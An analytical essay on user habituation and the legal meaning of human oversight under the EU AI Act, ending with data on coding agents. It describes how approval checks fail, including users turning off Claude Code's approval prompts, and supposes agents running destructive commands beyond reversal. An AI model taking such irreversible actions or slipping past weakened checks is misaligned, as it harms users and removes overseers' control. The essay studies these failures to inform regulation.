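# User habit and the legal meaning of human oversight of AI

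## Human oversight on paper and in use

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person monitors an automated system and can disregard, correct or stop it. Legislators require it where software helps decide who gets a loan, a job or a medical treatment. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025), Langer, Lazar and Baum name Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries with similar but less specific rules. Such rules seldom specify how attentive the person must be.

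Suppose a benefits office uses software to recommend whether to grant each claim. The office's manual requires a caseworker to review every recommendation before it takes effect. The log shows that the caseworker approved 980 of the last 1,000 recommendations, most of them within four seconds of opening the file. Should a court or regulator judge the office by its manual or by its log?

The office is invented, but real logs contain similar timings. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, studied a hospital campus in Singapore where software prompted physicians each time they opened the record of a patient who had had a urinary catheter for an extended period. The prompt reminded them to assess whether the patient still needed the catheter and to record a reason for keeping it. Physicians dismissed 91.2 percent of 66,049 prompts, and closed 72.5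 percent of all prompts in under three seconds. The average response time fell from 5.90 seconds the first time a physician saw the prompt to 2.43 seconds the sixtieth time, and interns and senior specialists behaved similarly. Dismissing a reminder is different from approving a machine's decision, so these figures don't estimate how often people rubber-stamp AI, but they show how quickly trained professionals can dismiss a prompt meant to make them think.

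### Three readings of the same duty

The **stated procedure** is what an organisation's documents, instructions or contracts say the overseer does. On this reading the benefits office complies, because its manual requires review and a caseworker with the authority to disagree sits at the screen. An auditor can confirm this with a checklist. Langer and colleagues suggest it might check that the overseer knows about the tendency to overtrust AI, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. A checklist takes little effort, but an office can tick every item even if nobody reads the files.

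The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an example from Poland in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. The rules provided for human oversight by letting advisers override the algorithm, but advisers had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

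**Observed practice** is what overseers do, as shown by logs, timings, approval rates or inspections. The benefits office's observed practice looks bad, but the two figures in its log deserve different weight. The approval rate (the share of recommendations that the human accepts) proves little alone. If 20 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, a caseworker who rejected exactly those 20 would approve 98 percent, but so would one who rejected 20 files at random and caught, on average, fewer than one of the errors. The approval rate is also ambiguous for VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases, which the EDPS treats both as a possible sign of trust in the tool and as a reason to doubt that the officers were judging for themselves.

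The four seconds are harder to explain, but the caseworker may have read some files the day before, or may skim the simple claims to spend twenty minutes on a difficult one. Varying the pace this way departs from the manual but could catch more errors than an even pace would. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which takes up an older literature on automation, argues more generally that the field of human factors tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although few of its remedies would work without that variation. An inspector would therefore want the whole spread of review times as well as the average.

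A log, however detailed, also cannot show whether an overseer who did not intervene was paying attention. An overseer who watches closely and rightly leaves the system alone produces the same outcome as one who is not watching. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, say the difference is that the watchful overseer would have stopped a defective output had there been one. Finding out whether an overseer would do so requires giving them a defective output.

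**Tested capability** is how well overseers catch known errors planted in their work. Suppose the office adds 50 wrong recommendations to the caseworker's queue. If she rejects 41, she does well on this reading despite her four-second reviews, presumably because the errors are obvious. If she rejects six, she does badly, whatever the manual requires. The manual therefore suggests compliance, the log suggests a breach, and the test could support either conclusion.

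Security screening already tests whether operators catch threats. Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends the technique mainly to keep operators alert, but it also measures their detection rate.

Langer and colleagues point out that testing requires people who know how to run and interpret such studies, that results from one setting may not carry over to another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat a test after a software update or a change of staff. Some errors also cannot be planted for a test. Fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so two competent examiners may disagree about whether a given refusal was a mistake. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge considered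 artificially raising the rate of signals to keep operators attentive, but warned that they would stop trusting a computer if its failures were artificially increased.

Of the three, tested capability comes closest to the purpose of an oversight rule, which is to have a person stop some errors from getting through. It is also the most expensive to establish. Logs cost little and accumulate every day, and their best use may be to help an inspector decide where a test is worth running.

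### Why overseers stop looking

Even diligent operators can leave a gap between manual and log. Bainbridge, writing about process plants, observed that a designer installs a computer because it controls the process better than the operator can, and then asks the operator to check that the computer is working properly. If the computer weighs more factors, and faster, than a person can, the person cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". Experiments on vigilance had already shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. Plant managers tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The same objection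 applies to any rule that tries to secure attention by requiring a click or a signature.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, measured it with 80 undergraduates on a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses, while the others had only their instruments. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

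The experimenters had told these students that the instruments were always accurate and that the aid was not. The students underrated the aid, guessing that about 82 percent of its directives were correct when the true figure was 94 percent. Knowing that the aid could be wrong did not protect them when it was, which is a problem for any checklist that counts such awareness as a safeguard. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. That result favours the aid if a legislator wants fewer errors in total, but not if the legislator is relying on the human to catch the machine's errors, which is where the students did worst. Undergraduates are not pilots, but experience does not seem to remove the problem. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, and accuracy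 fell significantly at every level of experience when the suggestions were wrong.

*Habituation* is the fading of attention to a repeated prompt or warning. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 102 students for three weeks as they installed phone apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Some apps asked for alarming permissions, such as the right to sell the user's browsing data. The students had been told to refuse these apps and had passed a quiz on which permissions counted as dangerous. Their average refusal rate still fell from 87 to 64 percent. It fell more slowly among students whose warnings kept changing appearance, and attention partly recovered after a day without warnings.

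Habituation differs from habit, as Vance and colleagues explain. Habituation is involuntary and affects what a person notices, whereas a habit is a learned act that a cue sets off. Wang and colleagues modelled the habit side with a simple formula:

H(t+1) = H(t) + α × (a(t) − H(t))

H measures the strength of a physician's habit of dismissing the prompt on a scale from 0 to 1, and starts at 0. The term a(t) equals 1 if the physician dismisses the prompt at time t and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast the habit forms. With α at 0.05, twenty dismissals in a row bring H to about 0.64. In the hospital's data, the odds of dismissing the next prompt were about 64 to 81 percent higher when H was one standard deviation higher. In other words, the habit reinforces itself. A clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, compared the routine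 to "whack-a-mole".

Repetition may not be the whole explanation. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, considered both desensitisation and a rival hypothesis, that clinicians override alerts because they have too much to process. The difference matters when deciding who is responsible for the result. Overload points to staffing and targets, which the employer controls, while desensitisation points to the frequency and appearance of the prompt, which the software maker may have chosen.

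*Delegation* means letting a system act or decide without checking each step. It can be deliberate and sensible. Baum and Laux distinguish a human who acts as a "gate", whose contribution the process needs to produce a decision, from one who acts as a "switch", who can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. Someone who must click "approve" on every decision but does so without exercising judgment is a gate but, on their account, not an overseer. A person can also exercise control without touching individual decisions, by setting limits in advance and revising them after seeing how the system behaves. For example, nobody can supervise a car's emergency braking as it happens, but a person can adjust its sensitivity.

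The benefits office could delegate openly by letting the software grant small claims on its own, writing that into the manual, and giving the caseworker time to study the refusals. The caseworker who spends four seconds on each claim has also delegated, but nobody decided on this or set limits. Users of coding agents, which write and run software for them, can choose to delegate through a setting called auto-approve.

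### Evidence of a breach, or the standard itself

Observed practice can be used in a legal argument either as evidence or as a source of the legal standard, and the two uses are easy to confuse. When it is used as evidence, the law already requires a certain kind of attention, and logs help to establish whether the overseer gave it. When it is used as a source of the standard, what overseers commonly do determines how much attention the law requires.

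Australian immigration cases show how practice can serve as evidence, although they did not involve AI. At 4:15 pm on 14 December 2016, a court set aside the cancellation of two men's visas. The minister cancelled them again at 8:18 and 8:25 pm, according to Migration Alliance (2017). In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), three Federal Court of Australia judges unanimously found that the minister had not given the merits "proper, genuine and realistic consideration", which required an "active intellectual process". A separate appeal before the same court was largely about how long the minister had spent on the material. The appellant argued that it was no more than 11 minutes, and the minister replied that it could have been up to an hour and nine minutes. The law set the standard in these disputes, and speed was imperfect evidence of whether the minister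 had met it. Donnelly (2018) agrees that the minister in *Carrascalao* had not engaged with the decision as a whole, but criticises the judges for going to some lengths to show that he had engaged with part of it.

The EDPS also treats habit as evidence. It proposes that when operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer (the organisation using the system) should presume that the system is operating autonomously and apply effective oversight to it. The EDPS offers this as practical advice and states that it is not interpreting the law.

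The benefits office might instead argue that every comparable office approves recommendations within four seconds, so that is what "review" means in this line of work. If a court accepts this, the log that pointed to a breach becomes proof of compliance. The same habit in a hundred other offices, which would otherwise suggest a hundred more breaches, then strengthens the defence.

The office's argument has some basis, since people who do a job know what is feasible, a standard that nobody can meet gives little guidance, and courts have long given weight to professional custom in medical negligence cases. But custom has authority partly because practitioners are presumed to have tried the alternatives and settled on what works. Habituation produces uniform conduct without that judgment, so a hundred caseworkers who all take four seconds may simply have grown used to the same screen. Vague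 rules leave the most room for the office's defence. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, particularly when an auditor accepts a justification written afterwards.

A de facto norm is a practice that people follow and come to expect, although no authority has adopted it. Ratification occurs when an authorised body deliberately accepts the practice as meeting a legal requirement. Conduct can gain legal weight, with or without ratification, through product defaults, technical standards, regulators' guidance, court findings on reasonable care, and treaty practice.

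## The EU AI Act: what Article 14 asks for

The invented benefits office would fall under one of these vague rules. The European Union's AI Act applies its main requirements, including human oversight, to *high-risk systems*. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that must undergo outside assessment under the product-safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out the eight areas that Annex III covers, including education, employment, law enforcement, and essential services such as credit and public benefits. Software that recommends whether to grant a benefit claim falls under Annex III.

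The Act divides duties between the *provider*, which places a system on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it under its own authority. Article 14 deals mainly with the provider's duties and Article 26 with the deployer's. Here the provider is the company that sold the software, and the deployer is the office that uses it. The caseworker's four-second habit formed in the office, on a screen that the provider designed, so either party might be held responsible for it.

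### The five paragraphs of Article 14

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, part of an online edition of the Act as it stood in July 2026, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. A provider can therefore break the rule before anyone has used the system. If the benefits software put the reasons for each recommendation three menus deep, the design might be unlawful even though a patient caseworker could find them.

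Under paragraph 2, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. Dealing with these remaining risks is demanding for the overseer, since Skitka's students did worst on the few events where their computer aid failed.

Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, such as a screen that withholds the "approve" button until the caseworker has opened the file. They can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a limit on how many files one person reviews in a day. Providers may use "either one or both", so some could leave most of the oversight work to deployers.

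Paragraph 4 lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be "enabled" to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
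- (e) intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Items (d) and (e) concern the power to override or stop the system, which an examiner can check fairly easily by trying the controls. Items (a) and (c) concern understanding, which takes more effort to check but is similar to what staff examinations usually measure. Item (b) requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, and awareness did not protect Skitka's students from it. A provider might try to satisfy item (b) with a banner reminding users that the system makes mistakes, but most users would probably stop noticing it after a few weeks.

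Paragraph 5 applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 14 sets no other numerical requirement. How many more errors the second person catches depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 30 percent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9 percent. If both have grown used to the same screen and are fooled by the same faces, the figure could stay close to 30 percent.

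The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refused entry. When police use "post-remote" identification, which works on recordings after the event, Article 26 still forbids them from basing any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person solely on the system's output.

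### What the deployer owes

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers. They must take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions, and they must monitor it on the basis of those instructions. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". If they have reason to think that following the instructions may itself create a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. They must also keep any automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months.

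An algorithm like the one in the Polish employment offices, which advisers could formally override, might satisfy item (d) of Article 14(4) by design. But Article 26 also requires the deployer to give the people overseeing the system "authority" and "support". The advisers' workloads and the managers who discouraged overrides would be the deployer's failings under that article, and no improvement to the software would fix them.

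In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner who prepares companies for the Act reports that many deployers misread this division of labour, concluding from the provider's long list of obligations that compliance "is the vendor's job". The practitioner expects organisations to be tested on whether they can produce evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system. This is advice to clients and doesn't bind regulators, but the duty to keep logs means that some of the evidence will exist whether or not it helps the deployer.

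### Must deployers carry out the provider's measures?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find a gap between the two articles. Providers can meet part of Article 14 by specifying measures for deployers to implement. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this general obligation "does not clearly extend to establishing complex oversight mechanisms". They read the duty to monitor as requiring only passive observation, and suspension when risks arise, which leaves assigning competent people as the only explicit oversight duty. They conclude that providers must design for oversight and tell deployers how to achieve it, but that deployers "are not required to implement those measures in practice".

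Suppose the provider of the benefits software instructs its customers to limit each caseworker to 60 files a day and to run a monthly exercise with planted errors. If Gardhouse and colleagues are right, the office can appoint a trained caseworker, give her the authority to disagree, and ignore both the limit and the exercise.

The wording of Article 26 gives the opposite view considerable support. Paragraph 1 requires deployers to use systems in accordance with the instructions "pursuant to paragraphs 3 and 6". Paragraph 3 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". It would be strange to protect the deployer's freedom to decide how to implement these measures if it were free not to implement them at all. If, as Gardhouse and colleagues accept, providers must instruct deployers on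 the measures, a deployer that ignores them is not following the provider's instructions.

Paragraph 1 imposes a duty and refers to paragraph 3 when doing so, which counts against the narrow view that the deployer has no duty to take the oversight measures. Read alone, paragraph 3 supports the narrow view. It is a saving clause, which states what the other paragraphs leave untouched, and lawyers do not usually find new duties in such a clause. It mentions the measures in passing, perhaps because the drafters assumed a duty that they never wrote down. But the narrow view has an awkward consequence for Article 14. If a provider relied heavily on measures for the deployer, the deployer could lawfully decline to take them, and a high-risk system could run without most of its planned oversight and with nobody in breach.

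The better reading is therefore that deployers must implement the measures but may choose how. The office could decide who runs the monthly exercise and on which day, but could not skip it. In its guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, reads Article 14(3) the same way, saying that the provider supplies the measures and the deployer "must implement them". The guide is not binding, and no ruling has settled the point.

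Part of the worry remains, because if the provider's instructions require only "appropriate human review", the deployer has to implement nothing more specific. Providers have a commercial reason to keep instructions short, since every measure takes up their customers' time. Gardhouse and colleagues note that effective oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the main attraction of an AI agent, which is that it works by itself.

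### What a Spanish inspector might ask to see

AESIA's guide, last revised in December 2025, gives some idea of what an authority would look for. It grew out of a Spanish pilot scheme in which companies tried out the Act's requirements, and its two running examples are an insulin pump and a system that proposes how much aid to grant to families. For the aid system, the agency recommends that a public official analyse the applications one by one and validate each proposed amount. It is wary of letting such a system act before a person reviews the results, because harm to someone's rights may be hard to reverse. Organisations usually buy such software because they have a high volume of cases, and the agency concedes that checking every action is often impossible at that volume.

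The guide has something relevant to each of the three readings of an oversight duty. For observed practice, the system should record both the action it proposed and the action the responsible person finally took. An inspector could compare the two to find the approval rate, but could identify the four-second reviews only if the log also recorded times.

To test capability, AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The aid system might propose an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and the official would have to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct range. The deployer then analyses the answers to judge whether its staff can monitor the system. The agency confines this mode to test environments, since a planted error in live use could lead to a real one. That is prudent where the error would be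 a wrong insulin dose, but officials who know they are in a test may read more carefully than they do in their ordinary work. Threat Image Projection partly avoids this problem because it tests security screeners during their real work.

The guide ends with a list of 32 documents that can help companies build the technical file required by Article 11 of the Act, which authorities and assessment bodies use to judge compliance. The documents are all manuals, statements of requirements or descriptions of how the organisation is to govern the system. They include a manual for the forced-error mode but no record of how many forced errors the staff caught. An inspector who worked only from the list could confirm that the office had a test without learning whether its caseworker had passed. The inspector could also ask for the results, and Article 26 obliges deployers to cooperate, but the list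 makes it easy to forget to ask.

### Which reading fits the text

The wording of Article 14 suggests that oversight is a capability to be tested. If people "can" oversee a system "effectively", they could do so successfully if the need arose, and the natural way to check is to create situations in which they need to intervene. The word "enabled" supports the same reading. A caseworker who has a manual and an override button but misses nearly every wrong recommendation has hardly been enabled to oversee the system. The qualification "as appropriate and proportionate" limits how much a provider must do for her, but reading it as permission for ineffective oversight would be a stretch.

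However, the way authorities check compliance favours stated procedure. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk system must meet the requirements when the provider places it on the market or puts it into service, whether or not anyone is using it yet. No deployer has any logs at that point. A careful provider would present results from trial users, but the Act sets no detection rate for them to reach, and describing the interface takes much less work. Article 26 goes further for banks and other financial institutions by deeming the monitoring duty fulfilled if they comply with the internal governance rules of financial services law. A bank's written arrangements can therefore be enough to fulfil that one duty, whatever its staff do.

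Observed practice has no comparable place in Article 14, but it becomes the main consideration once the system is in use, through the monitoring duty and the retained logs. Evidence of actual use is also harder to dismiss than a general complaint about rubber-stamping. Article 26 requires oversight by people with the necessary support, and thousands of four-second reviews are some evidence that the office has not given its caseworker enough time.

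So none of the three readings fits the whole Act. It sets a goal that only a test could confirm, accepts documents as the first proof, and then produces records of conduct that may contradict those documents. Where they conflict, regulators should decide which to believe by looking to the goal, because the purpose of oversight under Article 14(2) is to prevent harm, and a manual can't do that if nobody follows it. A regulator who took that view would give most weight to a test of the caseworker, but it is uncertain whether regulators will. The technical standards that will specify the oversight requirement are still unfinished, and a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply.

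### Where user habit enters

Three provisions let the behaviour of ordinary users affect what the Act requires, and they do not all pull the same way.

Article 14(2) requires oversight to address the risks that arise when people use a system as intended or under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", a term defined in Article 3(13). The Commission's draft guidelines describe such misuse as by definition outside the intended purpose. That purpose includes the "conditions of use" that the provider specifies in its instructions and sales materials. If the instructions for benefits software require the caseworker to read each file, approving files unread departs from those conditions and is arguably misuse. It is also easy to foresee, because experiments have for decades documented the tendency to over-rely on automated output, and Article 14(4) itself names it.

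Under Article 14(2), the office's appeal to common practice supports the opposite conclusion. As more offices approve claims in four seconds, the habit becomes more foreseeable, so the provider must do more to address it and has less excuse for a design that ignores it. Advertising the product as a way to "clear a claim in four seconds" would not help the provider either, because that would make quick approval part of the intended purpose, and Article 14(2) also covers the risks of intended use.

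An argument from custom is stronger under Article 8. The European Commission's *Article 8* requires systems to meet the Act's requirements in light of "the generally acknowledged state of the art on AI and AI-related technologies". A provider might argue that everybody uses one-click approval, so the law cannot expect more. The words "generally acknowledged" lend this some support. But the state of the art concerns technology, and ordinarily means the best that a field knows how to do, which may be well ahead of what most firms sell. On that reading, the widespread use of one-click screens would matter less than engineers' knowledge of how to build better ones. A national agency has published instructions for a forced-error mode, for example, so the idea is no longer exotic. Still, what counts as generally acknowledged will depend partly on what the industry adopts, so the standard may be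 low if the industry adopts little.

Data on user habit can inform the monitoring that Article 72 requires of providers. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, providers must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime, and use it to evaluate whether the systems continue to comply. This may include data from deployers. The European Commission's *Recital 155* explains that providers should be able to take account of experience of use and correct problems in time. Effective oversight is among the requirements, so a provider that learns of the caseworker's 980 quick approvals has grounds to ask whether its screen still allows anyone to oversee the system effectively.

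The provider may not see users' habits. Article 72 covers the performance of "high-risk AI systems", and a provider could take that to mean the software's accuracy and not the user's conduct. The office might also withhold its logs, since Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers only "where relevant", and sensitive operational data held by police forces is excluded altogether. The monitoring plan could settle some of this. In the older text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, the Commission had to adopt a template for the plan by February 2026 in an implementing act, which is binding. For the text as amended in 2026, the commentary *Article 72* gives a deadline of 2 September 2027 for guidance that includes a template. A template that included approval rates and review times would make these habits much easier to see.

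### A delay in which habits can settle

These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for the products in Annex I, but a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The Council of the EU gave the amendments final approval in late June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. It lists missing technical standards among the reasons for the change. The deployer's duties in Article 26 begin on the same dates, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* notes.

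A habit can form in much less than sixteen months. The physicians in Singapore had more than halved their response times by the sixtieth prompt. A caseworker who handles 50 files a day would reach her sixtieth file on her second day, and would make some 17,000 further decisions before the Act required anyone to ask how she made them.

Her employer would adapt too. Once it discovers that one person can clear 400 files a day, it may plan its staffing around that figure and promise applicants an answer within the week. Slower review would then require more staff, and the employer could truthfully tell a regulator that it has no budget for them. Providers meanwhile learn which screens customers prefer, and customers under pressure are unlikely to choose one that makes them wait. By December 2027 all of this may look like the normal way to do the job, although nobody with authority will have approved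 it.

A transitional rule could preserve some of these arrangements for longer. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in service before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. The draft gives that date as 2 August 2026. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the benefits office bought its software early enough, it could therefore keep the same screen for years after the general deadline.

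Providers could also use the extra time to run the tests that Article 14 seems to call for, and deployers could compare their logs with their manuals before an inspection. Practices adopted during the delay do not gain legal force merely because they came before the rule applied, and a provider that ignored a foreseeable misuse in that time would find it hard to claim later that the misuse was a surprise. Data protection law applies throughout and has its own test for whether a person took a real part in a decision. But none of this requires a regulator to look at Article 14 before the new dates, and by then habits will be harder to change than they would have been to prevent.

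### Adding a human does not change the class

In draft guidelines published on 19 May 2026, the Commission says that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by putting a person at the end of the process. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and human involvement "cannot change the purpose and area" in which the provider intends the system to work. Oversight is required because a system is high-risk, so it cannot also exempt the system from the high-risk rules. If the caseworker's presence removed the benefits software from the high-risk class, Article 14 would no longer apply, and no one would have to find out whether she was paying attention.

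Human involvement can still matter indirectly. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system from high-risk classification if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns in earlier decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The Commission interprets these conditions narrowly, and none applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that evaluates personal aspects such as someone's reliability or economic situation. Software that gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions may count as preparatory, but software that produces "a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case" does not, because it plays a decisive role even if a person signs the decision. The office's software is therefore high-risk, however diligent the caseworker is.

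The exemption for detecting patterns contains one of the few official descriptions of a good review. Such a system may influence a completed human assessment only with "proper human review". The Commission interprets this as a meaningful and comprehensive review in which the reviewer weighs the system's result together with the factors considered in the original assessment. A review lasting four seconds would rarely meet this standard. But the condition concerns how the provider intends people to use the system, and the provider assesses for itself whether the exemption applies. It could therefore obtain the exemption by promising proper review in its documentation, before any review has taken place.

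These guidelines are a draft and will not be binding even when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* by Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. No final version appears to have come out by early December. Secure Privacy still expects authorities to start from the Commission's interpretation, so a provider that departs from it will want to document its reasons. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that the guidance the industry had been asking for came out in the same week that the rules it explains were postponed.

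### Agents that Article 14 does not reach

An AI agent is a system that can pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and acting with limited supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents are AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, because no provision classifies them as high-risk merely for being autonomous. The classification depends on what the agent is used for. An agent sold for writing and testing ordinary software, booking travel or managing a calendar serves none of the purposes in Annex III, so Article 14 does not apply to it unless it is also part of a product covered by Annex I. An agent sold for ranking job applicants is high-risk even if it is far less autonomous.

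General-purpose agents are harder to classify, since the same product can tidy a spreadsheet or rank job applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether authorities may look beyond the provider's stated purpose to how people actually use an agent. The Commission's draft partly addresses this. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Forbidding a use in the terms of service does not help a provider whose advertising promotes it. DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that the standard may be hard to meet because many providers already advertise their products for recruitment or public-sector decisions. User habit has some influence,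 since a common use is foreseeable, but the test still depends on what the provider publishes. A coding agent whose marketing, examples and contracts all cover only software development should not be classed as high-risk.

A company that adapts an AI agent outside the high-risk rules to score job applicants can bring it under those rules by changing its intended purpose, and can take on the duties of a provider. Splitting the job among several agents does not avoid the rules, because the Commission would assess linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. The exemption for narrow procedural work would not then apply to an individual component. People who use AI for purely personal activities have no deployer duties, under a provision reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

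Article 14 may be difficult to satisfy for high-risk agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the five abilities assume a person can follow the system's behaviour in real time and then halt or reverse it. Someone must specify in advance which events trigger an automatic kill-switch, which is hard for an agent that works in unfamiliar situations. A "stop" button can still halt the agent, but undoing its work requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist once the agent has sent a payment or deleted the only copy of a file.

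Even when an agent falls outside the high-risk class, the companies that make the most capable underlying models have separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks. The code of practice for those companies lists a lack of human oversight as a possible source of risk, but Gardhouse and colleagues find little in it about specific measures for controlling agents. The Act therefore does not determine how often an ordinary coding agent must ask permission or how carefully anyone must read the request. The maker chooses how often the agent asks by default, and users can change that setting.

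## Coding agents: how approval habits became the default setting

Most of the commands that a coding agent runs on a programmer's computer are routine, such as running a test, but a bad one can delete a database or publish a password. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally showed the user each command or file change and waited for approval before carrying it out. In August 2026 Anthropic gave most of these approval decisions to a second AI model by default, arguing that users were approving almost everything anyway. Most coding agents fall outside Article 14, so the company didn't need a regulator's agreement.

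### The prompts and the ways around them

Users who tired of the prompts could write a rule that approved a type of command in advance, or click "don't ask again". They could also start the agent with all prompts turned off, using a setting that Anthropic had labelled "dangerously". A safer option was a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent can do little harm. But in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the engineer John Hughes explains that a sandbox takes upkeep, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that uses the network breaks the isolation. Hughes reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93 percent of the prompts they saw.

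### What experienced users did

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions. The company's researchers could follow a piece of work from start to finish in records of Claude Code use. Records from other businesses' agents that run on Anthropic's models covered more kinds of work, but showed only individual actions.

Among Claude Code users who had signed up since 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user, and the median turn takes about 45 seconds.

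Anthropic interprets both trends as a single change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore sees the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring.

The interruptions are weaker evidence of monitoring than they seem. A user who sees every action in advance can stop a bad one by rejecting it, but once the prompts are off, the only way to stop it is to interrupt. Interruptions could therefore rise even if users paid the same attention or somewhat less. Many interruptions also happen for reasons other than correcting the agent. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent happened because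 the user had enough help to continue alone.

Anthropic's researchers acknowledge in a footnote that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. They add that the default settings pushed new users towards approving each action, so some of the shift may reflect the product's design. There may also be a selection effect, since people who reach 750 sessions are those the tool suited, and they may have been more willing to trust it from the start. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised the same data more sceptically, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

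Among Anthropic's own staff, the study found that interventions instead fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People should need to intervene less as a tool improves, so a change in how often they do so does not show whether they are watching. Showing that would require a count of the errors users let through, which the study does not have.

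The data are also limited to one company's models over a few months, and Claude classified them because privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying records. In business use, Claude found some human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. The researchers treat these figures as upper bounds because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

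### From usage data to advice for regulators

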